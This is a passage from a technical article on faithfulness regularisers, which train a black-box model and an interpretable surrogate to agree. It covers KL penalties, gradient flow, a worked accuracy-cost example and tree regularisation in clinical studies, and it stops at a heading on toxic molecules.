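# Faithfulness regularisers: training interpretable model branches to match black-box predictions, and what this costs in accuracy

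## What is a faithfulness regulariser, and why add one?

A faithfulness regulariser is an extra term in a machine-learning system's loss function, which training minimises. The term grows when an accurate but opaque model and a simpler, human-readable model give different answers, so lowering the loss brings their answers closer together. Researchers add it because they want to use the readable model to explain the opaque one, and the explanation is unreliable if the two models' answers often differ.

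In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to predict outcomes such as death in hospital for intensive-care patients with sepsis, using 35 vital signs and laboratory results per hour. They also fitted a small decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the same measurements, to reproduce the network's predictions. For death in hospital, the tree and the network agreed on 81% of test examples. On the other 19%, a doctor following the tree would reach a different answer from the network's. One of their mortality trees also assigned high risk to some young patients with no organ failure and low risk to others who had it. With agreement near 81%, a doctor reading the tree cannot tell whether the network makes the same odd predictions or only the tree does.

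The black box is a network, *f*, and the interpretable branch is a tree, *g*. Ordinary training minimises a task loss, which measures how far *f*'s predictions are from patients' actual outcomes. A regulariser is a term added to the task loss to favour some models over others. A faithfulness regulariser is the disagreement between *f* and *g*, multiplied by a regularisation weight, λ. At λ = 0, the disagreement has no effect on training. Raising λ favours closer agreement, even if *f* predicts patients' outcomes less accurately. The accuracy cost is the task performance lost relative to the same model trained at λ = 0.

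Wu and colleagues penalised a slightly different quantity, the average number of questions in the tree that mimics the network. This keeps the network simple enough for a small tree to copy but, unlike a penalty on the disagreement itself, does not act directly on the 19%.

### The two older options

The older way to pair a decision tree with a neural network is to train the network first, then fit the tree to its predictions, as Craven and Shavlik did in 1996. Such a tree is a surrogate, an interpretable model fitted to the outputs of a black box. LIME, a widely used tool from 2016, fits a linear surrogate around a single input instead of one tree for the whole model. Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020) point out in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* that fitting a surrogate after training cannot harm *f*'s performance, because *f* doesn't change. But this approach gives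 no control over how well the surrogate fits. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) observe in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* that if the fit is bad, the user can usually do nothing about it. A larger tree might fit better, but at some size people can no longer read it.

The alternative is to drop *f* and let a short tree, a rule list or a small linear model make the decision. The model is then its own explanation, so the two cannot differ. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends this, arguing that it often loses no significant accuracy on structured data with meaningful features. She also argues that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell when it is wrong has reason to trust neither model.

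A regulariser added during training falls between these options. The designer keeps a flexible *f*, as in the surrogate approach, but trains it so that a readable *g* can describe it. Plumb and colleagues present their method, ExpO, this way, with the regulariser's weight setting the trade-off between accuracy and explanation quality. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) treats the approach as a separate paradigm, in which an external method produces the explanation and the predictive model is trained so that this method explains it well. It also cautions that the explanations may still be unfaithful on inputs unlike the training data.

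A disagreement penalty need not reduce accuracy much, because on many tasks a large number of different models predict almost equally well while relying on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that a designer can therefore choose among these models on grounds other than accuracy. If a hundred networks predict sepsis deaths about equally well and a small tree can copy three of them, a disagreement penalty can steer training towards those three with little loss of accuracy. However, the Rashomon effect also means that *g* can match *f*'s predictions while relying on different features.

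### Fidelity, faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

Fidelity measures how well *g*'s predictions match *f*'s, while accuracy measures how well a model's predictions match the true outcomes. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, note that researchers compute both with the same formulas, but use the black box's output in place of the true outcomes for fidelity. A tree that reproduces all of a network's predictions, including its mistakes, therefore has perfect fidelity and the same accuracy as the network.

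Faithfulness is a stronger demand. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and consider it dangerous to confuse the two. A judge who sees a risk score with a convincing but unfaithful explanation may act on reasons the model never used.

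A hypothetical hospital ward shows how fidelity, accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness differ. Suppose a model *f* flags a patient as high-risk whenever blood pressure at admission is below 90. Hospital protocol assigns exactly those patients to high-dependency beds, and staff follow it for all 500 patients in the test set. A decision tree *g* that flags patients only if they are in a high-dependency bed will match *f* on all 500, so its fidelity is 100%. If *f* is right about 430 patients, both models have an accuracy of 86%. Doctors will find the tree's explanation plausible, since patients in those beds are usually very ill. But the explanation is unfaithful because *f* doesn't use the bed assignment. If one patient's recorded pressure is changed from 80 to 120 and the bed assignment stays the same, *f* no longer flags the patient, but *g* still does.

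Rudin describes a real dispute of this kind. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin argues that ProPublica therefore could not establish from its linear model what COMPAS computes.

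Treating fidelity as evidence of faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state explicitly. The ward example is a counterexample, at least on the 500 test patients. Low fidelity is still strong evidence against *g*, since a model that gives different answers cannot be a correct account of *f* on those inputs, but high fidelity is much weaker evidence in its favour.

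One remedy is to measure agreement on more inputs than the data set contains. Plumb and colleagues add random noise to each input and measure how well *g* matches *f* on the resulting nearby inputs. This would help in the ward example, because some of the altered patients would have normal pressure and a high-dependency bed. But no real patient in the data has that combination, and a network's output on inputs unlike its training data may reveal little about how it handles ordinary ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem by defining an explanation as faithful if it predicts, within a set tolerance, the effects of a stated family of interventions (deliberate changes to the input), and if the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a looser criterion, that the explanation should help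 an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

None of these tests measures the reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all current measures as proxies whose results can vary with the task and the model, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem. The name "faithfulness regulariser" is therefore an overstatement. In most versions, the optimiser reduces infidelity, which is a gap between outputs, and any gain in faithfulness needs separate evidence.

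### Distillation, KL divergence and stopped gradients

Faithfulness regularisers take much of their method from distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 compressed a large ensemble by fitting a small model to its predictions. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its standard form, in which a small student model learns from both the correct labels and the probabilities produced by a large teacher model. A temperature setting first flattens those probabilities, so that the student also learns which wrong answers the teacher gave relatively high probabilities.

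However, a student model needs different training for explanation than for compression. Hinton and colleagues found it useful to add a small term for the true labels to the loss, because a small model usually cannot match the teacher exactly and does better to err towards the correct answer. This is sensible for compression but a defect for explanation, because *g* misrepresents *f* if it is right about a patient where *f* is wrong.

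Distillation doesn't guarantee a close match either. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports student image classifiers whose predictions differed considerably from their teachers', even when the students had the capacity to copy them perfectly. In some of those experiments, the student generalised better as a result. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how closely student language models agreed with their teachers and how well they performed. A good task score for *g* is therefore poor evidence that *g* copies *f*.

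Disagreement between the two models' probabilities is usually measured with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. It is zero when the models give identical probabilities, and it grows quickly when one gives a near-zero probability to an outcome that the other gives a high probability. Its value also depends on which model is the reference. If *f* puts a patient's risk of death at 90% and *g* puts it at 70%, the divergence is about 0.12 with *f* as the reference and about 0.15 with *g*.

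That number alone does not determine which model will change. Training uses gradients to work out which small change to each adjustable parameter would lower the loss, then makes those changes. If *f* predicts 90% and *g* predicts 70%, the disagreement can shrink because *g* rises, *f* falls, or both move. Stopping the gradient through one model means treating its output as a fixed number during this step, so that the penalty changes only the other model. The same penalty can therefore produce very different systems, depending on whether the gradient is stopped and for which model.

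### Three designs under similar names

The literature uses "distillation loss", "fidelity loss" and "alignment regulariser" without much consistency, so the name rarely settles which model moves.

In the most familiar design, *f* stays fixed and *g* is trained to match it. Examples are ordinary distillation into a readable student and the version of Parekh and colleagues' system that interprets an already trained network. *f* keeps its accuracy because it doesn't change, but *g* is too simple to match it completely, so some disagreement remains. *g* may also predict outcomes less accurately than the same small model trained directly on them, which matters if people act on *g*'s predictions.

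The reverse design moves *f* towards *g*. Rachidi, Bozorgpanah and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data*, used it to predict five-year survival for 812 patients with a bone-marrow cancer at Helsinki University Hospital. They first trained a logistic regression (a simple weighted-sum model) on two features, age and a blood enzyme called LDH, and froze it. They then trained a neural network on 18 features, with a KL penalty for departing from the frozen model's risk scores. They ranked the network's features using SHAP, a method that scores each feature's contribution to a prediction. Without the penalty, an antibody fragment ranked first. As intended, age and LDH became the top two features at every positive penalty weight they tried.

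Any drop in accuracy in this design falls on *f*. Rachidi and colleagues found that accuracy stayed close to the unregularised network's 0.689, and their best regularised network reached 0.721. That is a difference of about four of the 122 test patients, too few to claim an improvement. The network's task loss on the test set rose gradually with the regulariser's weight, so its probabilities got somewhat worse even though its yes-or-no answers stayed about as accurate. The two-feature model on its own scored 0.697, so the network had little accuracy to lose by moving towards it.

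ExpO also belongs here. At every training step, it fits a new linear model *g* to *f* around each training example, and the penalty changes *f* to make these fits better. Only *f* is kept when training ends.

In a joint design, both models are trained at the same time. In the main version of Parekh and colleagues' system, *g* takes some of *f*'s hidden layers as input, converts them into a small dictionary of attributes and predicts from a weighted sum of those attributes, while a penalty on disagreement between the two models affects the training of both. *A Joint Learning Framework for Bridging Defect Prediction and Interpretation* (2025) takes a similar approach to predicting software bugs, and states that its output-fidelity loss is equivalent to the standard distillation loss. Unlike in standard distillation, the predictor does not stay fixed.

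Joint training can make either model less accurate, so a fair account compares the results with both *f* trained alone and *g* trained alone. It can also produce agreement without explanation. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* cites a 2021 finding by Jethani and colleagues that when one model selects parts of the input and another predicts from the selection, the selecting model often learns to encode the answer in its choice. It might keep the first word of a review to signal a positive verdict and the last word to signal a negative one. The predictor can then score well from a single uninformative word, but a person who reads that word learns nothing about why the review was classified as positive.

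## How does the extra loss work, and when must it cost accuracy?

Most faithfulness regularisers fit one training objective:

total loss = L(*f*, *y*) + α L(*g*, *y*) + λ D(*f*, *g*)

Here *y* is the true outcome, L is the task loss and D is the disagreement between the two models, averaged over a set of inputs. The weight α is zero if *g* only has to copy *f*, and positive if *g* should also predict outcomes well. Some systems add more terms. *SurroCBM* (2023), which explains a given black box through learned concepts, adds one loss for recovering the input from the concepts and another for keeping the link between concepts and labels explainable.

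D usually covers a finite sample of inputs. Vidal and Ferry contrast this with methods that require *g* to equal *f* on every input in the domain. A black box that met this stricter requirement would compute the same function as some small tree or linear model, so it could not be more accurate than the best of them. A penalty with a finite λ leaves some disagreement, and *f* can still be more accurate than *g* on the inputs where they disagree. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) call perfect agreement in some sense undesirable because they want the network to handle examples that a small tree would struggle with.

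### Measures of disagreement

Squared error, (*f* − *g*)², is the simplest choice. It gives a gap of ten percentage points the same penalty whether the predictions are 50% and 60% or 89% and 99%. KL divergence penalises the gap more heavily near 100%.

The direction of the KL divergence matters when *g* must give the same prediction for inputs on which *f* gives different predictions. Suppose one leaf of a small tree contains two patients, and *f* puts their risks of death at 99% and 50%. With *f* as the reference, the KL penalty is lowest when the leaf predicts the average, 74.5%. Squared error gives the same result. With *g* as the reference, the penalty is lowest at about 91%, because this version heavily penalises *g* for giving much probability to an outcome that is very unlikely under *f*. The tree would then overstate the group's average risk under *f*. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and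 colleagues, 2025), a method for extracting concepts from image classifiers, avoids this distortion by using the original model as the reference.

Label agreement, the share of inputs on which both models give the same yes-or-no answer, makes a poor training loss. It treats predictions of 49% and 51% as a disagreement but 51% and 99% as an agreement. Also, a tiny change to a network's parameters usually leaves label agreement unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Researchers therefore tend to train with squared error or KL and report label agreement afterwards.

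Decision trees cause a similar problem, since the standard algorithms for fitting them have no useful gradient. In *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2019) avoid it by alternating between two steps: they refit the tree to *f* with an ordinary algorithm, then hold the tree fixed while they update *f*.

### Which model the gradient changes

A squared-error penalty acts equally on both outputs, but a KL penalty does not. A classifier usually produces a raw score, called a logit, and converts it into a probability. If *f* predicts 90% and *g* predicts 70%, with *f* as the reference, the KL gradient is 0.20 in size for *g*'s logit and 0.12 for *f*'s. If *f* predicts 99.9% instead, the sizes are 0.30 and 0.006. The penalty therefore hardly moves a very confident black box, even when it is wrong, and *g* makes nearly all of the adjustment.

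If the designer freezes *f*, the gradient changes only *g*. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) proves that the KL divergence can then reach zero, provided that the class of surrogates contains one that reproduces *f* exactly and has the lowest possible complexity penalty. This assumption rarely holds when the surrogates are small trees and *f* is a neural network. When it fails, raising λ doesn't help. If *g* has no other loss, λ only rescales the objective and doesn't change which *g* is best. If *g* also has a task loss, the ratio of λ to α sets how much weight copying *f* gets relative to predicting outcomes.

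If *g* is fixed during the update, *f* receives the gradient of its own task loss plus λ times the gradient of the penalty. The frozen two-feature model for bone-marrow cancer worked this way. ExpO keeps refitting *g*, and Plumb and colleagues also pass the gradient through the fitting procedure. This extra path contributes nothing if the fit is exact, because the penalty is the same squared error that the fit has just minimised, so a small change in *g*'s coefficients doesn't alter it. Each update then treats *g* as fixed, but *g* follows *f* at the next refit, whereas a frozen *g* doesn't change.

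In joint training, both models receive gradients. *A Joint Learning Framework for Bridging Defect Prediction and Interpretation* argues that its fidelity loss should help the bug predictor as well as the interpreter, by making the predictor capture more discriminative features. However, the outcome depends on which model is flexible enough to change its predictions to match the other's.

### A case with an exact answer

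This worked example is original, although Lee and colleagues prove a closely related result. Suppose half of a hospital's patients take drug A and, independently, half take drug B. The risk of readmission is 70% for patients who take exactly one of the drugs and 30% for those who take both or neither. Let *y* be this risk itself, with no random noise. The black box *f* is unrestricted, so it can give a different prediction for each combination of drugs. The interpretable branch *g* is linear, so it must add a fixed amount for each drug.

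Patients on drug A have an average risk of 50%, and so do patients who don't take it. The same is true of drug B. The best linear model therefore predicts 50% for everyone and is off by 0.2 for every patient. Its mean squared error, R, is 0.2² = 0.04.

Joint training minimises the following quantity, where E is the average over patients:

E(*f* − *y*)² + λ E(*f* − *g*)²

Because *f* is unrestricted, the problem splits into a separate one for each input. Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives (*f* − *y*) + λ(*f* − *g*) = 0, and so:

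*f* = (*y* + λ*g*) / (1 + λ)

The best *f* is a weighted average of the true risk and *g*'s prediction. It follows that *f* differs from *y* by λ(*g* − *y*)/(1 + λ), and from *g* by (*y* − *g*)/(1 + λ). Substituting both into the objective reduces it to:

(λ / (1 + λ)) × E(*g* − *y*)²

For any positive λ, this is lowest when *g* is the best linear fit to *y*. The mean squared error of *f* is then (λ/(1 + λ))²R, and the mean squared disagreement between *f* and *g* is R/(1 + λ)². With R = 0.04, the results are as follows.

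| λ | *f*'s predictions for the two risk groups | Error of *f* | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68% and 32% | 0.00033 | 0.0331 |
| 1 | 60% and 40% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 52% and 48% | 0.0324 | 0.0004 |

The regulariser doesn't improve *g*. In every row, *g* predicts 50% for everyone and its error is 0.04. Giving *g* its own task loss would change nothing, since *g* already minimises that loss. Agreement rises only because *f* gradually loses the interaction between the drugs, which made it more accurate than *g*. At λ = 9 the two models agree closely, but neither helps a doctor much in deciding which patients need follow-up.

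When λ is close to zero, *f*'s error grows with the square of λ, while the disagreement falls in proportion to λ. A weight of 0.1 removes 17% of the original disagreement of 0.04 and adds very little error. At larger weights, the same reduction in disagreement adds more error. Moving from λ = 1 to λ = 9 removes another 0.0096 of disagreement but adds 0.0224 to *f*'s error.

Yes-or-no accuracy would not reveal this error, because with a cut-off at 50%, *f* sorts every patient into the same group at λ = 9 as it does without the regulariser. Lee and colleagues obtain the same formula for local explanations. Their *g* is a separate linear model for each neighbourhood of inputs, fitted to *f* rather than to *y*. If the penalty on *f* counts only the gap at the centre of each neighbourhood, *f* again settles at (*y* + λ*g*)/(1 + λ). They also analyse a hard limit on how far *f* and *g* can disagree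 in each neighbourhood. This lets *f* equal *y* wherever the limit allows, whereas the penalty moves *f* away from *y* wherever *g* is wrong. But they warn that a hard limit may reduce performance too much where the data don't fit the simple model.

### When the cost disappears

In the worked example, *f* loses accuracy in proportion to R, the error of the best available *g*. If *g* can express the task, R is zero and increasing λ doesn't reduce *f*'s accuracy. Adding the feature "takes exactly one of the two drugs" to the linear model would make R zero. But *g* would then be as accurate as *f*, which removes the main reason for keeping a black box.

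A designer can also reduce R by making *g* more complex or by having it cover fewer inputs. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted simple surrogate models to black boxes in regions of different sizes. Agreement generally rose as the region shrank, even when the surrogate was just as simple, but each explanation then applied to fewer cases.

If a neighbourhood is very small, it may contain so few points that *g* can match any *f* on them. The penalty is then zero and the regulariser has no effect. Lee and colleagues show that a neighbourhood needs at least *d* + 1 points to constrain a linear model with *d* features, and at least 2ᵏ + 1 to constrain a tree of depth *k*. For the 35 measurements in the sepsis data, a linear *g* would need at least 36 points in each neighbourhood.

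A frozen *f* keeps its accuracy whatever the value of R. In the drug example, the disagreement would simply remain at 0.04.

#### Gains on small samples

The worked example assumes exact knowledge of every patient's risk. Real training uses a limited number of noisy outcomes, and a flexible network can fit the noise. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) analyses this setting by treating interpretability as a restriction on which models training may choose, such as a requirement that a simple surrogate approximate the model well.

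A model's error has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model that the restriction allows. Estimation error is the additional error from choosing a model using limited data. A restriction can never lower the approximation error, but it can lower the estimation error by leaving fewer ways to fit noise. For example, suppose the best possible network misclassifies 5% of patients, but training on a few hundred records produces one that misclassifies 11%. If training is restricted to networks that a small tree can approximate, the best of these might misclassify 7%, and the one that training produces 9%. The restriction then improves accuracy by two percentage points, even though it excludes the best possible network.

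Extending the drug example shows when such a gain is likely. Suppose that, without the regulariser, *f* fits noise that adds a mean squared error of 0.04, while *g* is simple enough to avoid nearly all of it. If the noise is unrelated to *g*'s errors, λ = 1 reduces *f*'s error from 0.04 to 0.02. The best λ equals the noise error divided by R. With more data, the noise error might fall to 0.01, in which case the best λ would be 0.25 and the gain would shrink from 0.02 to 0.002. An accuracy gain on a small data set is therefore weak evidence that the same penalty will help on a large one, unless *g* already fits the task well.

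ExpO's results on the "day" data set fit this account. Plumb and colleagues note that the relationship between its inputs and outcomes is very close to linear, so a penalty that favours local linearity should do little harm. The mean squared error fell from 0.001 to 0.000002.

Wu, Keoliya and colleagues (2024) provide a less certain example in *DISCRET*. They estimated treatment effects by combining a black box with a rule-based model, using the weighted average (*f* + λ*g*)/(1 + λ) from the derivation. On a study of premature infants, the error in the estimated average effect fell from 0.138 to 0.120 on test data but barely changed on training data (0.081 to 0.082). They suggest that the rules reduced variance by focusing the black box on fewer features. However, each test figure has a reported spread of 0.014, so the difference of 0.018 is hard to interpret.

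They also tested whether any second model would help as much, by combining the black box with another neural network. The error rose to 0.300. But the second network's own error was 0.229, compared with 0.150 for the rules, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of using rules from that of using a more accurate second model. The combined model also isn't self-interpretable, as their results table indicates.

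#### Many solutions with similar accuracy

The Rashomon effect, on which Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues' method relies, is another reason to expect little loss of accuracy. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

The drug example shows a limit to this argument. With exact risks and squared error, only one set of predictions is best, and no linear model can match it. Alternative solutions can exist when, for example, the task needs only yes-or-no answers, the data are too few to tell two models apart, or the models differ only on inputs that never occur. A designer might also accept a small loss in accuracy, but this may not increase agreement much. In the drug example, allowing *f* an error of 0.001 reduces the disagreement only from 0.04 to about 0.028. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues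 acknowledge that in many domains an accurate network that a small tree can describe may not exist.

The argument is stronger when several explanations lead to the same prediction. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that produces a new set of linear weights for each input and predicts with them. Suppose the outcome is the first feature plus three times the second. For an input of 2 and 4, the correct weights of 1 and 3 give 14, but so do weights of 7 and 0. The task loss is the same for both pairs, even though weights of 7 and 0 wrongly imply that the second feature has no effect.

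Their regulariser requires the weights for one input to predict the network's output at nearby points as well. In a test on artificial data, the true effects of two features at one chosen input were 0.67 and 0.90. The unregularised network gave both features weights close to zero, while the regularised network gave 0.66 and 0.91. Test error was 0.0118 with the regulariser and 0.0115 without it, and the true function had an error of 0.0100 because of noise. The regulariser therefore greatly improved the explanation with very little loss of accuracy. Hammer and colleagues also report no trade-off on a collection of public data sets. In principle, the penalty can still reduce accuracy, because it discourages the network from curving sharply between neighbouring points, and some tasks need that.

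### What agreement implies about accuracy

The accuracies of *f* and *g* on the same cases can differ by at most the share of those cases on which the models disagree. Suppose *f* is right about 920 of 1,000 patients, and *g* gives a different yes-or-no answer for 50 of the 1,000. If *f* is right about all 50, *g* is right about 870 patients. If *f* is wrong about all 50, *g* is right about 970. With 95% agreement, then, *g*'s accuracy must be within 5 percentage points of *f*'s 92%. At the 81% agreement in the sepsis study, the accuracies could differ by up to 19 points.

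Pinsker's inequality gives a similar bound for probabilities. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, and it is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the distance to √0.01 = 0.1, so the two models' risks for that patient differ by at most ten percentage points. The bound holds for either direction of KL because the distance is symmetric. Bhusal and colleagues use the inequality to justify their KL penalty. They state it for the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance, so their limit for the same divergence is 0.2.

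Two models can have a low KL divergence and still make different decisions. Risks of 54% and 46% have a divergence of only 0.013 but fall on opposite sides of a 50% cut-off. A low average can also hide large gaps for individual patients. If the models match exactly for 99% of patients and the overall average is 0.02, the other 1% have an average divergence of 2, roughly the divergence when *f* predicts 99% and *g* predicts 13%.

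### Measuring the cost fairly

The drop in accuracy depends on which model's predictions people will use. In one comparison in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917, while an interpretable model fitted directly to the outcomes had 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose regularised training produced an *f* with an AUC of 0.910 and a *g* with 0.905. If people use *f*, the AUC is 0.007 lower than the original black box's. If they use *g*, as Parekh and colleagues suggest when faithfulness is the main aim, it is 0.012 lower than the black box's but 0.005 higher than that of the directly fitted interpretable model. If a paper doesn't specify which model people will use, the change it reports could be any of these figures.

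The λ = 0 baseline for *f* should have the same architecture and tuning as the regularised *f*. A *g* that learns only from the disagreement penalty has no such baseline, since at λ = 0 it receives no training. The fair comparisons for *g* are with the same kind of model fitted directly to the outcomes and with a surrogate fitted to the unregularised *f*.

The effect of a given λ depends on the scales of the task loss and the penalty, so a weight of 9 could be severe in one system and negligible in another. A sweep over λ, like the one Bhusal and colleagues report for their KL penalty, shows how much agreement the model gains for each drop in accuracy. Researchers should choose the final weight on validation data, because picking the best test result from a sweep makes the regulariser look better than it is. They should report the task loss alongside accuracy or AUC, since the drug example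 shows that predictions can get worse while their ranking stays the same.

Training is random, so one run per setting isn't enough. Plumb and colleagues ran 20 trials of each model and reported standard errors and t-tests against the unregularised version. On the "day" data, a version of ExpO that needs less computation had an average error of 0.0058 with a standard error of 0.0088, so a single run could have been very misleading. But repeated runs don't remove the uncertainty from a small test set, such as the one in the bone-marrow cancer study.

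The extra loss also lengthens training. The computation needed to fit ExpO's local models grows with the cube of the number of features. A faster version varies one randomly chosen feature at a time, which doubled the speed of each training step on a data set of songs with 90 features. For tree regularisation, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues describe the running time as less than twice that of a simpler penalty. This holds for their speech-recognition data, where one pass took 3,977 seconds instead of 2,117, but on the sepsis data the time was about two and a half times as long, at 2,015 seconds instead of 822.

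## Can a black box be trained so that a simple model describes it well?

Between 2017 and 2020, three groups published methods that train a black box, *f*, so that a readable model, *g*, describes it better. Tree regularisation favours networks that one short decision tree can copy. ExpO and the method of Lee and colleagues instead favour networks that have a simple description around each input. All three methods improved the descriptions, but the reported loss of accuracy ranged from almost none to the network's whole advantage over a simple model.

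These methods are dated in that they were tested on small networks, but the idea is still in use. Like ExpO, the 2026 regulariser by Hammer and colleagues checks each explanation on nearby points, although their network produces the linear weights itself.

### Penalising the length of a tree

Tree regularisation penalises the average path length, which is the number of questions a person must answer to reproduce a typical prediction. To compute it, Wu and colleagues run the network on a set of patients, round each predicted risk to yes or no, and fit a decision tree to those answers. They then average the number of questions on each patient's path through the tree. If half the patients reach an answer after two questions and half after six, the average path length is four. In their 2021 article, Wu and colleagues explain that penalising the total number of questions in the tree instead could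 discourage an accurate tree that handles most patients quickly and needs long branches only for a few unusual ones.

Like label agreement, this penalty has no useful gradient for training. A tiny change in the network's parameters usually leaves the tree unchanged, but occasionally it flips a prediction and the path length jumps.

Average path length has no usable gradient, so Wu and colleagues use a second, small neural network to estimate it from the first network's parameters. During training, they record the parameters at each step, compute the true average path length for each set, and fit the estimator to these pairs. The estimator is differentiable, so training can use its gradient instead. The estimator does not need to be interpretable, and it plays no part in predictions.

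However, the estimator takes all of the network's parameters as input. Even a small network has thousands of them, and each training step gives the estimator only one new example. Wu and colleagues therefore add examples from randomly chosen parameters and from fresh training runs, and discard old examples as the network changes. They say the method is workable for networks with hundreds of nodes. A model with billions of parameters would need a different way to estimate the penalty.

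In a test on artificial data with a known rule, a strong penalty produced a network whose tree recovered the rule exactly. Seven of ten training runs gave trees with the same structure, and the other three were similar. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely from run to run.

On the sepsis and speech data, at average path lengths of 20 to 30, tree-regularised networks had an AUC 0.05 to 0.15 higher than networks trained with L1 or L2 penalties. These penalties simplify a network by shrinking its parameters. The gain is large, but a person would still have to answer more than 20 questions to reproduce one prediction.

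Agreement between the tree and the network ranged from 81% for deaths in hospital to 93% for the onset of AIDS in patients with HIV. The tree-fitting settings stay the same throughout training, and the penalty acts only on the tree's length. The penalty therefore directly shortens the tree, and any gain in fidelity is a side effect.

### A separate tree for each region

For a complicated task, there may be no short tree that matches an accurate network on all inputs. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) divides the inputs into regions before training and fits a tree to each. For intensive-care patients, doctors helped define the regions by severity of illness and type of unit. For patients with HIV, the regions were levels of immune suppression.

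Penalising the sum of the regions' average path lengths worked poorly because, in tests, it led the model to give everyone in some regions the same answer. If one region has an average path length of 2 and another has 8, cutting the first to zero, which means giving everyone there the same answer, lowers the sum as much as cutting the second to 6.

Wu and colleagues therefore penalised only the region with the longest paths. This protected the simple regions but made training unstable, because one region became more complex while the penalty was simplifying another. Training took about 900 passes through the data, nine times as many as with other penalties. They fixed the instability with sparsemax, a function that spreads the penalty over only the few most complex regions. The resulting networks were about as good, and training took a normal number of passes.

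The estimators also needed more care because each now had only one region's data. Standard tree-fitting software makes some random choices, so it can produce different trees for the same network. Fixing those choices reduced the estimators' mean squared error from 0.116 to 0.024.

In a demonstration with 250 noisy training points, the regional penalty improved both accuracy and simplicity:

| Training | Test accuracy | Average path length |
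|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| One tree per region | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The unregularised network was fitting the noise, so the gain in accuracy may not carry over to larger data sets.

On six data sets, fidelity averaged 0.89, ranging from 0.876 for wine to 0.910 for a task predicting people's incomes. Wu and colleagues give no comparable figures for unregularised networks, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the penalty. They don't aim for perfect agreement, and note that a stronger penalty brings fidelity near 1 but lowers accuracy. At very high penalty weights, their networks performed about as well as ordinary decision trees fitted to each region, so there was no longer a reason to use a network.

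The remaining 11% is less of a problem if a hospital runs both models, because software can compare their answers for each patient and withhold the tree's explanation when they differ. This check would not catch a tree that reaches the network's answer for a different reason.

An intensive-care specialist confirmed that a patient's level of consciousness, which appeared in the ventilation tree, is a key factor in decisions about ventilation. For one high-risk group, an HIV specialist preferred the tree from the regularised network to one trained directly on the group's data, because the network's tree captured more genetic information about the virus. Both specialists judged the trees' plausibility without testing whether the network used the same factors.

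The regional method also needs much more computation. On the critical-care data, one pass with an L2 penalty took 2.39 seconds. With five regions, preparing new examples for the estimators took 6.6 seconds and retraining them took 39.9, so a single update took as long as about 19 ordinary passes. With one tree for all inputs, the two steps took 5.9 and 21.4 seconds. Updating less often spreads this time over more passes. The 2021 article by Wu and colleagues reports that, on the speech data, retraining a single estimator every 25 passes added less than 4% to the average time. But regional estimators need frequent retraining, because a small change in the network can greatly alter one region's tree.

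### Neighbourhoods of molecules and recordings

Lee and colleagues present their method as a co-operative game between a *predictor*, the black box, and a *witness*, a simple model that describes the predictor within one neighbourhood of inputs. Training alternates between refitting the witnesses and updating the predictor. The game is co-operative because both steps reduce the disagreement between the predictor and the witnesses.

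An input usually belongs to several neighbourhoods, whose witnesses may give it different predictions. In the symmetric version of the game, all of these witnesses influence the predictor's output, while in the asymmetric version only the witness for the neighbourhood centred on that input does. The two versions gave almost identical results, but the asymmetric one trained faster, processing 20.6 sequences per second against 14.6.

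Randomly altering a molecule's atoms and bonds may not give a real chemical, so Lee and colleagues use other molecules in the data as its neighbours. These must have a similarity score above 0.6, based on shared chemical substructures. For time series, the neighbours of one moment are the moments just before and after it.

#### Toxic molecules

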